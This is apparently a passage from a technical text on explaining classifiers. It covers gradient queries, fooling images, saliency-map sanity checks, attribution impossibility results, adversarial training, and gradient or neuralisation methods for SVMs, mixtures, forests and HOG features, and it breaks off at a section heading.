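A gradient query gives a correct answer about the network's function, but the answer may reveal little about the concept the network is supposed to recognise. On the exclusive-or network, the search for an ideal positive example went from $(0.9,0.7)$ to $(0.6,0.4)$, but with a different starting point it could have ended at any point whose coordinates add up to 1. These points include $(0.5,0.5)$, which is equally far from all four training points, two of which are negative, and $(5,-4)$, which is far from all of them.

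An answer from backpropagation can mislead because of the network itself, because it uses a gradient, or because it reduces a non-linear function to one picture or a few numbers. Which of these is the cause matters when comparing model families, because forests and SVMs also need to be summarized.

### Confident answers to meaningless images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for images that networks classify with high confidence but people cannot recognise. They tested AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and LeNet, a smaller network for handwritten digits. One of their methods used the gradient search of Simonyan and colleagues to raise the probability of a class. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable, but AlexNet classified them with 99.99 per cent confidence.

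Their other methods did not use gradients. These methods altered images at random, kept those that raised the network's confidence, and repeated this for many generations. Altering individual pixels produced, within 50 generations, unrecognisable images that the digit network classified as each of the digits with 99.99 per cent confidence. The photograph classifier was harder to fool this way. Its median confidence was 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, though it reached at least 99 per cent for 45 classes. Evolving formulas that generate regular patterns, instead of altering individual pixels, raised the median to 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations.

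These searches only ran the network forwards, so the high scores it gave these images cannot be an artifact of the backward pass. Some of the images show why they scored highly. The image for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and many images repeated one element. Removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly, which suggests that the network responded to local details whether or not they formed an object. This might not have been apparent in a more natural-looking picture.

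Retraining a photograph classifier with the fooling images as an extra class reduced its median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. The digit network was as easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining as before.

The problem persists in newer networks. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) started from the desired class probabilities and worked backwards through each layer to an input. When a layer has more inputs than outputs, some changes to its input leave its output the same, and they added random amounts of these changes. (In the exclusive-or network, such a change leads from $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(5,-4)$.) For two vision transformers, they used derivatives to guide a numerical search from a random image.

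The networks classified handwritten digits with 91.5 to 99.8 per cent accuracy, and all of them gave the target digit a probability of at least 0.9 on the constructed images. The images for a one-layer network looked a little like digits, while those for deeper networks looked random. Pattichis and colleagues tested only digits and judged the resemblance by eye. They also deliberately added some of the noise in the deeper networks' images, so those images show noise that the networks can tolerate rather than features they use to identify digits.

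Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how varied the images that a network confidently assigns to one class are. They started with small colour images of random noise, each described by 3,072 numbers, and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90 per cent confident of the class. For a standard network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of the class varied in about 10. Much of this variety comes from the random starting images, but the search needed to change them very little before the network became confident.

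Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the cause was common to all *discriminative* models, which divide the whole input space among the classes, including regions that contain no data. The exclusive-or models partly support this. At $(5,-4)$, every tree in a forest with thresholds of one half votes "positive". The Gaussian-kernel SVM does better, because its output there is almost exactly zero. The mixture classifier with a standard deviation of 0.25 gives the positive class a probability of almost one, but it also assigns the point about $10^{-111}$ times the density of a training point, so a user can see that the answer has no basis in the data. Nguyen and colleagues proposed this kind of check, but no generative model of the time could handle their photographs well enough to test it.

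### Pictures that hardly depend on the network

Some methods based on backpropagation have a different fault because they alter the backward pass. *Guided backpropagation* sets negative rates to zero at each rectifier, which gives cleaner pictures. In the exclusive-or network at $(0.9,0.7)$, the rate for $h_2$ is −2, so the method discards it and returns $(1,1)$, although the true gradient is $(-1,-1)$. It would return $(1,1)$ for any negative weight on $h_2$.

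Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues designed two tests for this kind of insensitivity in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced the trained weights of a photograph classifier with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output, and recomputed the maps at each stage. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced. The plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to highlight regions of an image. The guided backpropagation maps stayed nearly the same even when no trained weights were left.

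The second test used new networks, trained until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of a set of randomly shuffled training labels. Such a network cannot have learned what a zero looks like, because its labels had nothing to do with the images. The gradient maps again changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence.

In the maps from integrated gradients, the bird in a photograph was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the contributions had lost all relation to the original ones almost immediately. With a black baseline, black pixels get a contribution of zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of the object survives. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces very similar pictures. People who judge a map by whether it outlines the object can easily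 accept one that has little to do with the network.

Later work narrowed the conclusion. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradient unmodified during backpropagation was sensitive to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the checks. In an ordinary photograph with only one object, the maps for a trained and a random network may both outline it. The checks therefore expose some bad methods on some tasks, but a method can pass them and still give wrong answers.

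### Contributions that cannot predict a change

People often use contributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. An applicant who learns that income contributed positively to a loan decision may conclude that a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this inference can be no better than guessing for a large group of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP (Shapley values applied to model predictions).

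The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output at the baseline, which may be one point or a whole data set. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of curves, one for each input, each input's contribution depends only on that input's curve.

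These properties cause trouble even in a simple case. Suppose that only income affects a model's output. The contribution of income must then be $f(x)$ minus the average output at the baseline. If the chance of approval is zero at a baseline income of zero and 40 per cent at the applicant's income, income contributes 40 percentage points. The contribution is the same whether the chance rises steadily with income or peaks at a lower income and is already falling at the applicant's income, but a raise would help the applicant only in the first case.

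The full theorem requires continuous inputs and a baseline that includes points outside the neighbourhood of $x$ that the user is asking about. The family of models must also be able to combine any behaviour under consideration near $x$ with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Under these conditions, no test that uses only the contributions can reliably tell two behaviours near $x$ apart. Such a test's guaranteed accuracy on one behaviour plus its guaranteed accuracy on the other is at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

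This describes the worst case, so networks trained on real data could behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested that on five tables of data and three sets of images, with ten networks for each. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all, for changes of up to 10 per cent of the input's range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs near the case, did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method was close to guessing.

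The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that, wherever the gradient exists, it correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in an input. At $(0.9,0.7)$ in the exclusive-or network, integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ give both inputs positive contributions, although raising either one lowers the output. The gradient is −1 for each input, so it has the right sign. The output changes at exactly this rate for any increase in $x_1$ and for decreases of up to 0.6, after which the slope reverses.

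For larger changes, one can run the model many times with altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether 5 per cent changes to ten inputs can move the output by 1 per cent, with no false alarms and more than 90 per cent of real effects detected. This assumes a limit on how steeply the model's output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

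The problem in the income example can also arise in models without layers or backpropagation. A random forest can behave quite differently near the applicant than at the baseline, so the exact Shapley values that TreeSHAP computes do not show what a raise would do either. Correlated inputs cause another problem for all model families. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of such inputs can be both faithful to the model and stable, because equally good models may rely on them to different degrees.

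Contributions can also mislead people who want to learn about the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation reduce to the weights when the model is linear. They therefore assign importance to the second sensor in the example from Haufe and colleagues, which records only the heartbeat. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested sixteen methods on artificial images where they knew which pixels carried information about the class. In one task, a version of exclusive-or, every image contained a T-shape and an L-shape, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depended on whether the two matched. Across the tasks, popular methods often did no better than random maps or edge detectors.

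That result depends partly on the definition of importance. Clark and colleagues counted a pixel as unimportant if it had no statistical link to the class, even though a network may use such pixels to cancel out noise. A method that correctly reported this use would get a lower score.

### Why a unit's favourite image can mislead

Feature visualisation, the search for an image that maximises a unit's response, can also be misled. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) made the output units of GoogLeNet appear to respond to arbitrary pictures, including the Mona Lisa. They added a detector that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that occur during a search. When the detector classifies the input as a photograph, the unit responds as before. Otherwise, a small circuit makes the unit respond to a different pattern, and the search moves towards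 that pattern. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In another network, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without any loss of accuracy.

Only someone who can edit the network can do this, so it mainly concerns auditors who receive a model from a company with something to hide. But Geirhos and colleagues also examined the original GoogLeNet, comparing how its units responded to photographs of a class and to the picture that maximised the score for that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the responses to the picture and to the photographs differed about as much as responses to photographs of unrelated classes. They became more similar only in the last third. The network therefore processes the picture largely differently from photographs of the class, though both raise the score.

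They also proved that the highest and lowest points of a function reveal very little about the rest of it. For example, if inputs range from 0 to 1, the linear models $0.9x_1+0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1+0.9x_2$ both have a maximum of 1 at $(1,1)$ and a minimum of 0 at $(0,0)$. But at $(1,0)$, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. Someone who knew only the two extreme points could not tell whether a new input would score high or low. The proofs cover neural networks, but also functions that always rise with each input and functions with a simple bowl shape. The problem comes from describing a function by its extremes, regardless of the model or the method used to find them.

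Geirhos and colleagues still consider these pictures useful for exploration, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis about a unit. They recommend also looking at real images that activate the unit.

### What goes wrong with the gradient itself

Gradients do have one fault of their own, which is that two functions can have almost identical values but very different slopes. Adding the ripple $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x_1)$ to the output of the exclusive-or network changes the output by at most 0.001 but changes the slope by as much as 10. The ripple would barely change the result of a test that covers part of an image or sets an input to zero.

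In a related result, recounted in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or training loss. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores, so adding the same function of the input to every score changes each score's gradient but none of the predictions. Users can avoid this particular problem by taking the gradient of the difference between two scores.

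Training can make gradients more informative. In *adversarial training*, the computer searches for the small change to each training image that does the most damage, and adjusts the network to classify the altered image correctly:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Bigr].$$

Here $L$ measures the error, $\theta$ represents the network's parameters and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. The aim is a *robust* network, one that small changes cannot fool. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues displayed, without special processing, the gradients of networks trained this way. These gradients followed the edges and other visible features of the objects, while those of standard networks looked like noise. Changing an image far enough along a robust network's gradient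 produced one that people could take for another class.

Robust training usually lowered accuracy on ordinary images when there was plenty of training data. Tsipras and colleagues explained this with a model that has no layers. One input agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time, and many others are each weakly related to it. With ordinary training, a linear SVM pools the weak inputs and is right more than 99 per cent of the time, but small shifts in those inputs reduce its accuracy to less than 1 per cent. With robust training, it relies on the first input and is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without the shifts. Linear models, like neural networks, can therefore rely on many faint clues that people would overlook.

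Other studies have also linked robustness to readable gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the link in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the inputs. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks to have gradients that make sense to people and found that this also made the networks more robust. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), networks with a strict limit on how fast their output can change also have more focused gradients.

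More robustness is not always better, though. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), gradients matched human perception in accurate, moderately robust networks but not in weakly or excessively robust ones. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports that people were better at recognising images optimised for a robust network than images optimised for a standard one. This advantage was smaller when the images instead showed how much an input could change without affecting a unit, particularly for changes made in the deeper layers.

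Robust networks also remain prone to classifying noise as objects. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones assigned a less varied set of images to each class. Even in the most robust networks, these images varied in about 250 directions on average, compared with 10 for real photographs. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only in a few classes where the number of directions was unusually low.

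A noisy gradient from a standard network is as correct as a tidy one from a robust network. The tidy one is easier to read because the robust network computes a different function, which responds to features people can see. A hospital that uses a standard network therefore learns little about it from a robust network's gradients.

### Measures that disagree

Researchers now have many measures of how faithfully an explanation describes a model, but these measures can conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. *Sufficiency* tests whether the model's score hardly falls when it receives only the inputs named in the explanation. *Comprehensiveness* tests whether the score falls a lot when those inputs are removed.

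Suppose a model scores how negative a film review is. It adds 0.8 if the review contains "awful", "dreadful" or both, and 0.2 if it contains "boring". A review with all three words scores 1.

| Explanation | Score with only this word | Score without this word |
|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 0.8 | 1 |
| "boring" | 0.2 | 0.8 |

"Awful" ranks higher on sufficiency because it preserves most of the score by itself, but "boring" ranks higher on comprehensiveness because removing "awful" changes nothing while "dreadful" is still there. Both measures are correct about the model, and a small decision tree could compute the same scores, so the conflict isn't specific to neural networks. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation has to determine the choice of measure, such as telling a rejected applicant the main reasons for a refusal.

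Some measures also favour certain methods by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that one measure checks only for completeness, so every complete method passes automatically. Tests that remove inputs have another problem, because an image with grey patches is unlike the images used in training. One remedy is to delete the pixels a method ranks highest and retrain the network without them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, reports that several methods came close to random rankings in earlier tests of this kind. It adds that later work found that filling the gaps with a fixed value can distort the results.

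Recent tests on language models are no more encouraging. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method for SAE Features* (2026) compares attribution scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated only weakly with the size of a feature's effect (about 0.26 to 0.28) and not reliably with its direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier correlated better with direction, at 0.41. Attribution scores this weak can help researchers choose which features to test first, but researchers still have to change a feature to find out what it does.

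## Can the same questions be put to models that are not networks?

Backpropagation computes derivatives, and any model with a smooth formula has them, including Gaussian-kernel SVMs and Gaussian mixtures. If gradient queries make networks easier to examine, they should do much the same for these two families. They should not help with random forests, because a forest's output changes only in jumps.

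### Gradients without a network

Like the gradient of a Gaussian-kernel SVM, the gradient of a Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of arrows. For one class $c$,

$$\nabla\log p(x\mid c)=\sum_k r_k(x)\,\Sigma_k^{-1}(\mu_k-x),$$

where $r_k(x)$ is component $k$'s share of the class's density at $x$. Each component pulls towards its own centre, in proportion to its share. When the two classes are equally common, the classifier decides by the sign of the log-odds, $\log p(x\mid +)-\log p(x\mid -)$, so the gradient of the decision is the positive class's pull minus the negative class's.

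In the exclusive-or example, suppose all four components have a variance of one half and equal weights. At $(0,1)$ the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{1+e^{-2}}{2e^{-1}}\approx0.43.$$

The component centred on $(0,1)$ exerts no pull there. The other positive component, at $(1,0)$, has a share of 0.12 and pulls by $2\cdot0.12\cdot(1,-1)=(0.24,-0.24)$. The two negative components have a share of one half each and together pull by $(1,-1)$. Subtracting the negative pull from the positive one gives a gradient of about $(-0.76,+0.76)$, so lowering $x_1$ or raising $x_2$ strengthens the positive answer. This gradient and the SVM's both reuse quantities that the model already computes for the prediction, so each takes about as much computation as a prediction.

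For every possible input, this mixture and the SVM trained on the same four points give the same label, but their gradients can point in opposite directions.

| Input | SVM output | SVM gradient | Mixture log-odds | Mixture gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | $(-1.16,\,+1.16)$ | 0.43 | $(-0.76,\,+0.76)$ |
| $(-1,2)$ | 0.31 | $(+0.58,\,-0.58)$ | 2.31 | $(-1.00,\,+1.00)$ |

At $(-1,2)$, raising $x_1$ slightly raises the SVM's output but lowers the mixture's log-odds. The SVM's output fades to zero far from the stored points, so its gradient there points back towards the data, while the mixture's log-odds keep growing. Both gradients are correct, but each reflects the choice of output to differentiate as well as the decision. The mixture is also overconfident in the way Nguyen and colleagues found networks to be. It gives $(-1,2)$, which is far from all the data, a 91 per cent probability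 of being positive, and the training point $(0,1)$ only 61 per cent.

### Flowers, digits and toxic chemicals

Gradient explanations of classifiers that are not networks predate most work on deep networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient of the class probability to explain any classifier's prediction. An SVM's own gradient can point the wrong way far from the data, and some classifiers have no useful gradient, so in these cases they differentiated a substitute model, a Gaussian mixture. To build it, they had the classifier label a set of points, placed a Gaussian of the same width on each point, and chose the width that made the mixture disagree with the classifier as rarely as possible.

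With this method, two classifiers that agree on every label get the same explanation, which removes the conflict in the table. But the explanation describes the substitute, so it can't show that two models reach the same labels in different ways.

One test used measurements of 150 iris flowers to tell one species, *versicolor*, from two others, *setosa* and *virginica*. It used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a flower by a vote among the four most similar ones. The gradients showed that the classifier separated *setosa* from *versicolor* by its smaller petals, and *virginica* by its larger ones. A single importance score for petal size would not have shown this difference.

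Another test used an SVM trained on 100 handwritten digits to distinguish twos from eights. It misclassified 5 per cent of new digits, and the substitute disagreed with it on 2 per cent of the test digits. The explanations for twos often showed the strokes they lacked compared with an eight, and adding these step by step turned some twos into eights. One training "two" was a mislabelled dash, and its explanation showed what to add and what to remove. The explanations were less distinct for test digits, and many eights never turned into twos.

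The most convincing test was to predict which chemicals cause mutations. Baehrens and colleagues trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. They then computed gradients for 4,512 other compounds, which required no substitute model because this kernel method outputs probabilities directly. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures were toxic and five were detoxifying. Nine of the ten toxic ones had mostly positive gradients, with an average rank of 19 out of 142. The tenth, which was rare in the data, ranked 81st. The five detoxifying ones had an average rank of 138.

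The gradients also showed an exception. Epoxides, one of the toxic groups, generally raised the predicted risk, but in steroids their gradients were just below zero, which matches a 1983 report by toxicologists that steroids are immune to this effect. Nobody had given the model any information about steroids or toxic groups, so this is good evidence that a gradient can recover real knowledge from a kernel model, at least when each input is a count that a chemist understands.

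A gradient can also be zero at a point where the inputs matter. The exclusive-or mixture has a zero gradient at $(0.5,0.5)$. Baehrens and colleagues suggest looking at the second derivatives in such cases. Near that point the mixture's log-odds are approximately

$$-2\,(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12),$$

which is the exclusive-or rule written as one product. Moving the inputs in opposite directions makes the answer positive, and moving them in the same direction makes it negative. Second derivatives reveal no interactions in a rectifier network, so for this query the mixture is easier to examine.

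### Maps of the brain

A Gaussian-kernel SVM has no weights that researchers could display as a map of the brain. The study *Robust Automated Detection of Microstructural White Matter Degeneration in Alzheimer's Disease* used such an SVM, so it needed an approximate method.

Gradients can cancel when one averages them over all scans, as they did in the exclusive-or SVM. Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2010), in *Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps*, therefore squared the derivatives before averaging them:

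$$s_j=\text{average over the data of}\;\Bigl(\frac{\partial\log p(t\mid x)}{\partial x_j}\Bigr)^2,$$

where $t$ is the class of the scan $x$, and $j$ is one location in the brain. Squaring the gradients of the exclusive-or SVM's output in the same way gives both inputs a score of 1.35 instead of 0.

They tried this on artificial images in which the activity of one region depended jointly on the class and on a second region, so that neither region was informative alone. A linear SVM was right half the time, no better than guessing, and a Gaussian-kernel SVM was right 90 per cent of the time. On real scans of eight people tapping the fingers of their left or right hand, the kernel SVM was right 99.1 per cent of the time. It stored on average 64 of its 80 training scans as support vectors, so looking through them would have meant looking through most of the data. In a 2011 journal article under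 the same title, Rasmussen and colleagues used the maps for three kinds of kernel classifier and concluded that the maps were versatile and took little computation.

A squared map doesn't show whether more activity at a location counts for or against a class. In *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging*, Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues tried to restore the signs. Six volunteers had watched a screen with a flickering checkerboard on the left half, the right half, both halves or neither. To create an exclusive-or problem, the researchers put "left" and "right" in one class and "both" and "neither" in the other.

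They then trained classifiers on different halves of the group and measured how well the resulting maps correlated. For squared maps of each class, the correlation was 0.76 to 0.78. For signed maps it was only 0.36, presumably because gradients of opposite sign cancelled. So they sorted the scans into clusters with similar images and similar gradients and made a signed map for each cluster, which raised the correlation to between 0.53 and 0.61. The clusters almost perfectly separated "left" from "right" and "both" from "neither", although the classifier's labels had not made these distinctions.

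The sorting step used a Gaussian mixture, a supposedly opaque model, to help explain another such model. This worked because this exclusive-or problem has only four kinds of case. A model with hundreds of interactions would need many more maps, whether or not it was a network.

### What to do about trees

A tree's output is constant inside each leaf, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist. The same is true of a forest. At $(0.2,0.6)$, the exclusive-or tree outputs "positive" with a gradient of $(0,0)$, although lowering $x_2$ by 0.1 would change the output.

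One remedy is to smooth the tree. Each test $x_j>0.5$ becomes a gradual switch,

$$s(x_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_j-0.5)/\tau}},$$

and an input follows both branches, with weights $s$ and $1-s$. The exclusive-or tree turns into

$$f(x)=s(x_1)\bigl(1-s(x_2)\bigr)+\bigl(1-s(x_1)\bigr)s(x_2).$$

With $\tau=0.1$, the output at $(0.2,0.6)$ is 0.71 and the gradient is about $(-0.21,+1.78)$, larger for $x_2$ because it is closer to its threshold. But the gradient depends heavily on the chosen width $\tau$. With $\tau=0.01$, it shrinks to less than 0.005 for $x_2$ and practically zero for $x_1$. Here, the gradient is informative only when the switch is wide enough to make the model differ noticeably from the tree.

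The other remedy is to keep the forest as it is and search for the smallest change to the input that alters the forest's decision. This is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take only whole-number values. Each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the input reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. The constraints require that exactly one leaf is active in each tree, that the input values lead to that leaf, and that the other class gets enough votes. A solver then minimises the distance from the original input. For the exclusive-or tree at $(0.2,0.6)$, the solution is to lower $x_2$ to 0.5.

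This answer is exact, and it is often more useful than a gradient because a person can act on it. A solver may take a long time to find it for a large forest, whereas computing the gradient of a smooth model takes about as long as making a prediction. Forests have no gradients, but exact answers like this one partly make up for that, as do exact Shapley values.

Other methods don't need derivatives, whatever the model. *Partial Responses* (Walters, 2025) splits a model's predictions into curves for single inputs and surfaces for pairs of inputs, and applies the same procedure to SVMs, forests, boosted trees and neural networks. In a test on exclusive-or data with nine inputs, the only term left was a surface for the two relevant inputs. Such a surface shows how two inputs interact over their whole range, which a gradient at one point cannot do. These curves and surfaces cannot show patterns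 that involve three or more inputs jointly.

### Rewriting other models as networks

A network, however, has many intermediate units between its input and output, and a researcher can compute what raises the activity of any one of them. A kernel SVM also has intermediate quantities, the input's similarities to its stored points, and a mixture has its components' shares. A researcher can differentiate these too, but they form only one layer, and it is already clear from the formula what each responds to.

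Methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output among the units of each layer in turn, rely on these intermediate steps. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, applied these methods to other models. They rewrite a trained model as a network that computes exactly the same function, and call this *neuralisation*. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) distinguishes neuralisation, which needs no retraining, from training a new network to imitate the model.

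The simplest case is *k*-means, a clustering method that assigns each input to the nearest of several centres. An input belongs to cluster $c$ if it is closer to $\mu_c$ than to every other centre $\mu_k$. The difference between two squared distances is linear, because the term $\lVert x\rVert^2$ cancels:

$$\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert^2=2(\mu_c-\mu_k)\cdot x+\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2.$$

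Each competing cluster therefore becomes one linear unit. A second layer takes a smooth minimum of these units, which is high only if the input is closer to its assigned cluster's centre than to any other. With centres at $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, for example, the unit that compares the two computes $1-2x_1$, so the assignment is attributed to $x_1$ alone.

Earlier work had done something similar for one-class SVMs, which learn from normal examples only and score how unusual a new example is. The model adds up the new example's similarities to the stored points. The negative logarithm of this sum is a smooth minimum of squared distances, so an example is unusual if it is far from all the stored points. Relevance can then go first to the nearest stored points and then to the input features, because a squared distance is a sum with one term per feature.

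Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, extended the idea to ordinary Gaussian-kernel SVMs. Their network has one linear unit for each pair of a positive and a negative support vector. For the exclusive-or SVM there are four:

| Positive point | Negative point | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | $2x_1-1$ |
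| $(0,1)$ | $(0,0)$ | $2x_2-1$ |
| $(0,1)$ | $(1,1)$ | $1-2x_1$ |
| $(1,0)$ | $(1,1)$ | $1-2x_2$ |

The next layer takes a smooth maximum over the positive points, separately for each negative point. The result for $(0,0)$ is high when at least one input is well above one half, and the result for $(1,1)$ is high when at least one input is well below one half. The output is a smooth minimum of the two results, so it is high only when both results are high. The network therefore computes exclusive-or as "at least one, but not both". At $(0,1)$ each smooth maximum is 1.13 and the output is 0.43, the same as the mixture's log-odds. The output has the same sign as the SVM's everywhere but, unlike the SVM's, doesn't approach zero far from the data.

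Passing relevance back through this network still requires choosing a setting between 0 and 1, which determines the reference point with which the method compares the input. At $(0,1)$, with the other settings matched to the kernel, a value of 1 gives each input a contribution of 0.38. A value of 0 gives $x_2$ the whole 0.76 and $x_1$ nothing, because $x_1$ is zero. In both cases the total is 0.76 rather than 0.43 because the method relies on an approximation. The approximation is most accurate when one pair of support vectors dominates, or when points of the same class are close together and the classes are far apart. Bley and colleagues found that intermediate values worked best in their experiments.

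An SVM with 2,500 support vectors in each class would need 6.25 million linear units. Bley and colleagues avoid computing these units one by one, and their explanation takes about as long to compute as two predictions. They also report that their method identified influential inputs more accurately than common methods that treat the model as a plain function.

Neuralisation makes the distinction between networks and other models less clear, because it rewrites a model such as an SVM as a network that makes identical decisions. The network's layers make those decisions easier to explain, even though nobody trained them. If being a neural network were a source of opacity, the rewriting would have made the SVM more opaque.

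### Turning hand-designed features back into pictures

The other advantage of networks is that one can usually differentiate them from the output back to the raw input. For a network that processes photographs, that input is the pixels. Before about 2012, most programs that recognised objects first converted the photograph into hand-designed features, then applied an SVM to them. The SVM's gradient led back only to those features, not to the pixels.

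The histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, was a popular choice. It divides an image into small cells and records how strong the edges in each direction are. The "gradients" here are changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not derivatives of a model. Researchers displayed the result as a grid of small star-shaped symbols. The SVM that used these features was often linear, so it was easy to interpret in terms of them, but this did not explain why a good detector would mistake a patch of water for a car.

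Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012) set out to turn HOG features back into pictures in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, work that became known as HOGgles. This is the pre-image problem again, for hand-designed features. They first searched for a matching image by following a numerically estimated gradient. The results were poor, probably because HOG is sensitive to noise and the search kept getting stuck in local minima.

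They then built four algorithms specifically for turning features back into images. One trained a detector for the given features, ran it over a large database, and averaged the images it responded to most. Another used a single matrix multiplication to find the most likely image, assuming that images and features jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. A third searched only among combinations of natural image patterns. The fourth and best learned two matching dictionaries of about 1,000 entries, one of picture fragments and one of their HOG features, from a million image patches. It expressed the given features as a combination of a few feature entries, then combined the corresponding picture fragments in the same way. Learning the dictionaries took a few hours, and each inversion took less than two seconds.

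To test the pictures, they had people sort 2,000 image windows into 20 categories, seeing only the inverted features.

| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Paired dictionaries | 38.3% |
| Search among natural patterns | 35.5% |
| Averaged database images | 28.2% |
| Most likely image | 25.8% |
| Standard HOG symbols | 19.1% |
| Standard HOG symbols, seen by doctoral students in the field | 23.3% |
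| Guessing | 5% |

After a short training course, non-experts did better with any of the pictures than even the experts did with the symbols they used every day. The features had always been visible, so the problem was that they had not been translated into something people can recognise.

The pictures suggested why detectors failed. When Vondrick and colleagues inverted the features of confident false alarms, the results looked like real cars, chairs and people. They also had 25 participants judge each of about 5,000 windows per category from the inverted features. Participants did about as well as the detector on cars, slightly better on chairs, and slightly worse on people. They made almost no mistakes when shown the original photographs of chairs. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that HOG itself discards too much information, so a better learning algorithm or more data would not remove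 these errors.

The conclusion depends on how faithful the pictures are. The dictionaries come from natural images, so they can add plausible details that the features do not contain. One version coloured grass and sky correctly, although HOG does not explicitly record colour. A false alarm may therefore look more like a car in the picture than the features justify. People's performance is also only a lower limit on what is possible with HOG, since they had to work from imperfect pictures.

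Two years later, Mahendran and Vedaldi showed that HOG could be differentiated. They rewrote it as a convolutional network, with fixed filters for the edge directions and further layers to pool and normalise the results. The network reproduced the standard HOG program's output, and its exact derivatives could be computed by backpropagation. They then inverted HOG with the same search they used for deep networks. On 100 photographs, the features of the recovered images differed from those of the originals by 28.1 per cent on average, compared with 66.2 per cent for HOGgles. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) gives the method's running time as about a minute per image, against two or three seconds for HOGgles. *See the Difference* (2015) also differentiated HOG directly, and used the derivatives to estimate the orientation of objects.

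This doesn't work for every hand-designed feature. Local binary patterns, which record only whether pixels are brighter or darker than their neighbours, change in jumps, as a decision tree's output does. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) notes that gradient methods cannot invert them, and trains a separate network to do it. The dictionary method, which needs no derivatives, also works on deep networks. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), Vondrick and colleagues used it to recover blurry but recognisable images from a network's last convolutional layer. The unbroken path of derivatives is therefore a convenience, which almost every network has and engineers can sometimes add to other systems with extra work.

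### A copyright tag and two classifiers

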